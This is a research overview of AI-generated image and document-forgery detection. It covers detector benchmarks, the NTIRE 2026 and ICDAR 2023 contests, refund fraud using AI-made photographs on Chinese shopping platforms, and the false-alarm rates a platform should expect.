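Retests do not always produce the same score. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports 77.8% for DRCT on EvalGEN, a set of images from five newer generators, while WildAIGC-Bench, a later benchmark from Ant Group, reports 50.9% on the same set. One possible reason is that DRCT is a training method that has produced several detectors with different networks and reconstruction models, so a score for "DRCT" may describe only one of them.

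### What the NTIRE 2026 leaders did differently

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2026) describes a contest that tested whether detectors could handle new generators and damaged images. The dataset contains 108,750 real images and 185,750 images from 42 generators. The organisers distorted half of the test images with up to five successive changes, such as blur, noise or compression, and ranked the 20 final teams by AUC on that half.

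Detectors often perform worse on distorted images. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues found that most of the 11 detectors they tested still identified real images correctly after distortion but caught far fewer fakes. The ninth-placed NTIRE team's detector had an AUC of 99.5 on clean images but only 83.4 on distorted ones.

The top two teams came from Ant Group and Ant International, not Alibaba. Both scored 97.2 on distorted images and 99.7 on clean ones, while the third-placed team scored 92.5 on distorted images. These teams relied on scale and variety, whereas DRCT is meant to make better use of fakes from a single generator.

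Ant Group's team combined six DINOv3 networks and trained them on millions of images, including output from Qwen-Image, GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro, distorting the images more heavily as training progressed. Ant International used about a million images and two copies of DINOv3-7B, one for high-resolution detail and the other for damaged images. Its full system checks 2.21 images a second on one Nvidia A100 processor, so a million uploads would take more than five days.

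The organisers kept images from most of the strongest generators, including Qwen-Image, out of the official training data. The leading entrants could still make their own images with some of these generators, so their scores are better evidence that up-to-date training data helps than that detectors generalise to unknown generators.

The sixth-placed team, from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, still used reconstruction as one way of making extra training images.

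In *Venus-DeFakerOne*, Ant Group's GuangJian Team (2026) trained one model on 12.5 million samples of generated images, face forgeries and edited pictures. To keep the training data current, an AI agent examines the model's mistakes, picks suitable generators and uses them to make similar fakes for the next round of training. The model averaged 87.5% accuracy on benchmarks of wholly generated images.

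### Images that circulated online

Detectors that do well on many benchmarks may still fail on fakes that people actually share. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 generated or edited images by following news events, fact-checks and social media posts. They added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers checked the evidence for each label, and the team did not use a detector to choose images.

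DRCT detected 29.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14.1% of the photographs. Its balanced accuracy was 57.8%, close to the average for the ten conventional image detectors in the test. The collection includes edited photographs, which the method was not designed to detect, but DRCT scored a similar 56.4% on DailyBench's wholly generated images.

Zijian Yu and Jun Lan, who co-wrote the paper, had been on Ant Group's winning NTIRE team. Yu and colleagues did not test the winning system, so its performance on these images is unknown. However, the best of the simpler detectors they trained for comparison averaged 95.0% on eight older benchmarks and only 60.6% on this one.

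General-purpose AI models that accept images did better, despite having no special training as detectors. Gemini 3.8 Flash led with a balanced accuracy of 79.2%, catching 60.0% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 71.1%, well above DRCT, though it wrongly flagged 12.4% of the photographs.

The general models can use knowledge of events as well as visual traces. Kimi K3 judged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire to be fake partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. The models also use clues around an image. On 126 images that had appeared inside posts or collages, cropping away the surroundings lowered the general models' average recall by 12.8 points but raised the conventional detectors' average by 5.0 points. GPT-5.6 judged one post fake because it carried a watermark from the video generator Sora, then judged the same scene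 real without the watermark. Some of the models may also have been trained on these images, which would make their lead look larger than it is.

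## Edited documents, refund photographs and labels on Alibaba's platforms

A forged invoice may be a genuine photograph with a single digit changed. Classifying the whole image as real or forged is of limited use, because a reviewer needs to know which part to check. Detectors for edited documents therefore often also mark the altered region, which is called localisation.

Image forgery localization produces a mask the same size as the image, with suspect pixels in white and the rest in black. *Self-Adversarial Training incorporating Forgery Attention for Image Forgery Localization* (Zhuo, Tan and colleagues, 2021), a Shenzhen University paper that Alibaba partly funded, limits the task to edits that change what a picture shows, such as pasting in an object or removing one. It excludes blurring and compression because they change a photograph's pixels but not its content.

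Edited text gives a detector very little to find. In RTM, a dataset that Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Toward Real Text Manipulation Detection*, the edits cover only 0.82% of an image on average. A detector that marked nothing would classify about 99% of those pixels correctly. Researchers therefore measure how well the marked region overlaps the edited one, using intersection over union (IoU):

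IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of edited pixels the detector marks, FP the number of genuine pixels it marks, and FN the number of edited pixels it misses. Suppose a changed price covers 1,000 pixels, and the detector marks 1,000 pixels, of which only 500 are edited. Its IoU is 500/1,500, or 33%. Another common measure, F1, combines recall with precision, the share of marked pixels that are edited. Both are 50% in this example, so F1 is also 50%.

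### The ICDAR 2023 competition

Alibaba Security helped run a contest on this problem in early 2023, as part of the International Conference on Document Analysis and Recognition (ICDAR). DataFunTalk's *ICDAR 2023 Competition on Detecting Tampered Text in Images* lists it as an organiser alongside Tianchi, Alibaba Cloud's contest platform, and two Chinese universities. Alibaba Group sponsored the prizes, worth 87,000 yuan, according to the notice *【数据科学赛】ICDAR2023 Competitionon*.

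Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe the contest in *ICDAR 2023 Competition on Detecting Tampered Text in Images*. The dataset had 11,385 images, including 5,500 edited ones with masks. One task was to classify each image as edited or not, and the other was to locate the edits. More than a thousand teams registered, and the two tasks drew 277 and 176 valid submissions. First prize for localisation was 40,000 yuan, twice that for classification.

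*阿里天池ICDAR 2023 DTT in Images 1* is an account by a team that came 10th out of 1,267 in the classification task. The team's models did well on screenshots but worse on other images of text, even though the edits in the screenshots had looked less obvious to the team.

### Edits made by hand

Some of the same researchers made RTM, including Alibaba's Jishen Zeng, who also co-wrote DRCT. It has 14,250 images, including certificates, contracts, invoices and screenshots from a large shopping platform. Twenty-five professional editors altered 5,986 of the images in Photoshop. They copied text within an image, pasted it from another, typed new text, or removed text by filling in or covering the background. Scripts made similar edits to another 5,258 images, and the remaining 3,006 are genuine.

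In the team's detector, ASC-Former, one network checks the image itself for mismatched text, and another analyzes three transformed versions of it. The first version brings out traces of JPEG compression, which an edit can disrupt, and the second isolates fine noise. The third shows the difference between the image and a recompressed copy, because recompression affects edited and untouched areas differently. ASC-Former weights each version according to how much its parts differ from one another.

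Training includes a contrastive loss, as in DRCT, but this one compares edited and untouched regions instead of whole images. Because edited pixels are scarce, the team also keeps examples from earlier training batches for comparison.

This table gives the IoU, in per cent, for ASC-Former and four of the 11 existing methods in the test. SegFormer and Mask2Former are general programs for dividing an image into regions, while CAT-Net v2 and DTD were designed to find forgeries.

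| Detector | Edits by hand | Edits by script | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASC-Former | 24.1 | 72.2 | 36.3 |
| SegFormer | 16.8 | 65.0 | 29.9 |
| CAT-Net v2 | 13.2 | 55.1 | 24.5 |
| Mask2Former | 8.9 | 76.3 | 23.3 |
| DTD | 8.7 | 39.0 | 18.3 |

All 12 detectors did far worse on edits made by hand than on scripted ones. Mask2Former was the best on scripted edits but found little of what people had altered by hand. Many datasets contain only automatic edits, so results on them probably overstate how well a detector would work against a careful forger.

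The general programs tended to miss edits, while the forgery detectors tended to mark genuine areas as edited. ASC-Former reduced both problems but did not solve either. It marked 44.8% of the edited pixels, and 65.7% of the pixels it marked had been edited.

Luo and colleagues also report that ASC-Former achieved an F1 of 80.7% in deciding whether an image contained any edits. This score is hard to interpret because the paper describes the test set in two incompatible ways. A program that called every image edited would score 67% if edited and genuine images were equally common, but 88%, higher than ASC-Former, if the test set had the same mix as the full dataset.

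### Forged screenshots

Zeng also worked on STFD, a 2023 collection of 4,094 forged smartphone screenshots, and its accompanying detector, STFL-Net. The screenshots show chats, money transfers and news pages. A screenshot copies the pixels on a screen directly, so its background is plainer than a photograph's and edits leave fewer traces.

That work's lead author later retested STFL-Net with other colleagues in *Toward Real-world Text Image Forgery Localization* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). After training on photographs of forged certificates, its F1 for marking edited pixels was 85.8% on other certificates but only 14.1% on the STFD screenshots. None of the seven detectors tested exceeded 30.7% on the screenshots, whatever their training data, but none had trained on STFD. The results are therefore evidence of poor generalisation, and detectors might still do well on screenshots like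 those they trained on. That may be why the contest entrant found them easier.

Yu and colleagues think the artificial training data is too uniform. They asked 67 experts and volunteers to make 16,750 edits in Photoshop and recorded every step. The participants had habits, such as using Content-Aware Fill to erase the original text in about 62% of text replacements. The team then generated new forgeries by combining the recorded steps in roughly the proportions that people used them.

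STFL-Net's average F1 on five sets of real edits rose from 20.5% to 39.9% when it was trained on these forgeries instead of DocTamper, an older artificial dataset. One of the five sets came from the same editing project as the forgeries, which favours the new data, but without that set the average still rose from about 21% to 35%. The gain on the screenshots was small, from 16.2% to 19.7%.

Forgers can also now use AI image generators instead of Photoshop. *Detect Any AI Counterfeited Text Image* (2026) criticises existing datasets of AI-forged text for relying mostly on generators from before 2023 and overlooking tools such as Alibaba's own Qwen-Image. A detector trained to find the edges of a pasted digit may miss a forgery in which a model has redrawn the whole receipt.

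### Refund claims with AI-made photographs

Chinese shopping platforms sometimes refund buyers without asking them to return the goods, especially if the goods are cheap or perishable. Buyers often need only a photograph as evidence. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people about how fraudsters exploit this. Seventeen were merchants and 13 were platform workers, including one person who was both.

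The interviewees described pictures of mould on durians, cracks along the edges of shoes and phone cases snapped in two. One merchant found that someone had used one doctored photograph to claim compensation from four shops. They also described buyers who really tore clothes or broke mirrors, and others who returned a different item. No AI-image detector would catch those frauds, because the photographs are genuine.

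#### What the study says about Taobao

Nine of the merchants sold on Taobao, and two of the platform workers had experience there. Seven merchants sold on Pinduoduo, a rival, and seven workers had experience there. Some merchants used more than one platform. The breakdown has no separate entry for Tmall, Alibaba's marketplace for brands.

Zhang and colleagues also compared refund policies. They list Taobao as allowing refunds without returns and using the buyer's credit record as a criterion, as JD.com does. They list price as the criterion for AliExpress, another Alibaba marketplace, and for Douyin.

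Most of the quotations give the speaker's role but not the platform, so the practices they describe are evidence about Chinese online shopping in general. Taobao may not follow all of them.

#### How people judge the evidence

Merchants often start by asking whether the damage is physically plausible. One doubted that a plastic phone case would snap neatly across the middle. Another rejected a claim about a detached zip because the zip was sewn completely into the garment. Merchants and platform workers also zoom in on suspicious edges, check the metadata to see which device took the picture, search for earlier copies online and ask colleagues for a second opinion.

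A common next step is to request a video or photographs from other angles. One platform worker said fraudsters usually couldn't produce them. This check is likely to become less reliable as video generators improve. It also burdens honest buyers, who may already have thrown away the item, such as a rotten durian. One merchant said most customers refused to supply an unboxing video.

Platform workers also consider the buyer's history. A buyer with a normal account may get the first few refunds automatically, while frequent claims lead to a manual review. This can catch repeat offenders whose pictures are flawless, but an account's history is weak evidence of whether a particular item arrived broken. Some platform workers recognised that they might rely too much on account history.

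#### What detection they have

The interviewees disagreed about the available tools. One platform worker said there was no internal AI verification tool, while others described automatic screening for suspicious accounts and batches of claims. A merchant had access to a platform's AI system but used it only when manual checks failed. Another merchant's tools mainly checked for watermarks and found nothing if someone had removed the watermark. Several people used general AI tools to check pictures, though one merchant found the results unconvincing.

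Some automation makes the problem worse. One platform worker said the chatbot could mistake an AI-generated picture for proof of a quality problem, and another said the automated process could grant a refund based on two pictures.

None of this is an official account from Alibaba, and it is unclear what checks Taobao now runs on refund photographs. The internet regulator praised Alibaba for its fingerprint matching, which could in principle catch a photograph reused in four shops, but not a new fake.

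#### Who bears the loss

Merchants seem to bear most of the losses. They can lose the goods, the payment and sometimes the cost of shipping both ways. They said appeals rarely succeed, and that recovering money is very hard once the platform has closed a case, even if the returned item is the wrong one. Platforms absorb some small losses. One worker said refunds of up to 20 yuan were mostly approved without a return and counted as an internal loss.

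Fighting a claim often costs more than paying it. Twelve of the 17 merchants said gathering evidence was a disproportionate burden. One fruit seller earned about one yuan per order, so reporting a single customer to the market regulator wasn't worth the labour. Eleven merchants also tried to protect their ratings, often by paying compensation to avoid a bad review.

The study can't show how common AI refund fraud is. The sample was small, the researchers relied on the interviewees' memories, and nobody independently checked whether the suspicious pictures were fake. Merchants may have overlooked convincing fakes and suspected some honest buyers.

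Zhang and colleagues suggest putting random patterns or unique codes on packaging, so that a buyer's photograph has to show the actual parcel. They also propose that platforms share fingerprints of fraudulent pictures without sharing personal data. The first idea seems more promising against new fakes, since a forger would need to reproduce a code that differs on every parcel. But it would not stop someone from breaking the item before photographing it.

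### Generated pictures of real products

Alibaba also sells goods through AI-generated pictures. *Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a merchant types a description of a garment and a diffusion model produces several pictures of it. The merchant chooses the best ones and lists the garment for sale, but starts making it only after enough orders have come in, which reduces the risk of unsold stock.

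The system learns from merchants' choices. One model predicts which pictures in a group a particular merchant will select, using details such as the shop's style and price level. The image generator then learns to favour the kinds of picture that merchant would choose. Alibaba reports that the AI-generated items had click-through and conversion rates more than 13% higher, in relative terms, than items designed by people.

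A perfect detector would correctly flag every one of these pictures, but the flag would not mean that the seller was dishonest. The buyer cares whether the finished garment matches the picture, which a detector can't determine. In a refund dispute, the listing picture could be AI-generated while the customer's photograph of a badly made dress is genuine.

The labelling rules also apply to Alibaba's own generation services, Qwen and Wan. But the company has released Qwen-Image and Wan 2.2 for download, and anyone running a private copy can leave out the labels. A platform would then need a detector to identify the content as AI-generated. It is unclear how accurately Green Net, Alibaba's commercial moderation service, recognises such content, or whether Alibaba has published any research on detecting AI-written text.

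### False alarms in a million uploads

Suppose people upload a million pictures and 1% of them, or 10,000, are AI-generated. DRCT achieved a recall of 96.9% on its team's own "Wild" images. A detector with that recall would flag 9,690 of the AI-generated pictures and miss 310. The number of wrong flags would depend on its false-alarm rate for the other 990,000 pictures.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
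|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,690 | 990 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,690 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 5% | 9,690 | 49,500 | 16% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, slightly more than half the flags are wrong. The assumed recall is also high for newer generators. If recall fell to 30%, DRCT's result on Qwen-Image in a later test, there would be 3,000 correct flags and still 9,900 wrong ones.

Platforms put a "suspected" label on content with traces of AI generation. A false-alarm rate of 1% may be tolerable for this label, since a platform can remove a mistaken one. At 5%, about five in six of these labels would be wrong, giving viewers good reason to ignore them and honest sellers good reason to complain.

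Refusing a refund does more harm, so it requires stronger evidence. Fakes may be more common among refund photographs than among uploads in general, which would make each flag more reliable. If 10% of a million refund photographs were fake, a detector with the same recall and a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 96,900 correct flags and 9,000 wrong ones, making about 92% of its flags correct. Automatic refusal would still deny refunds to 9,000 honest buyers.

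It would be more reasonable for a platform to respond to a flag by asking the buyer to return the item or send another photograph. For a cheap or rotten item, even that may cost more than the refund. If a platform does refuse, it should have evidence other than the score, such as a reused photograph or a mark on the parcel that doesn't match. For an edited picture, a mask showing the altered area would also give the buyer something specific to dispute, though the results on hand-made edits suggest that the mask would often be wrong.
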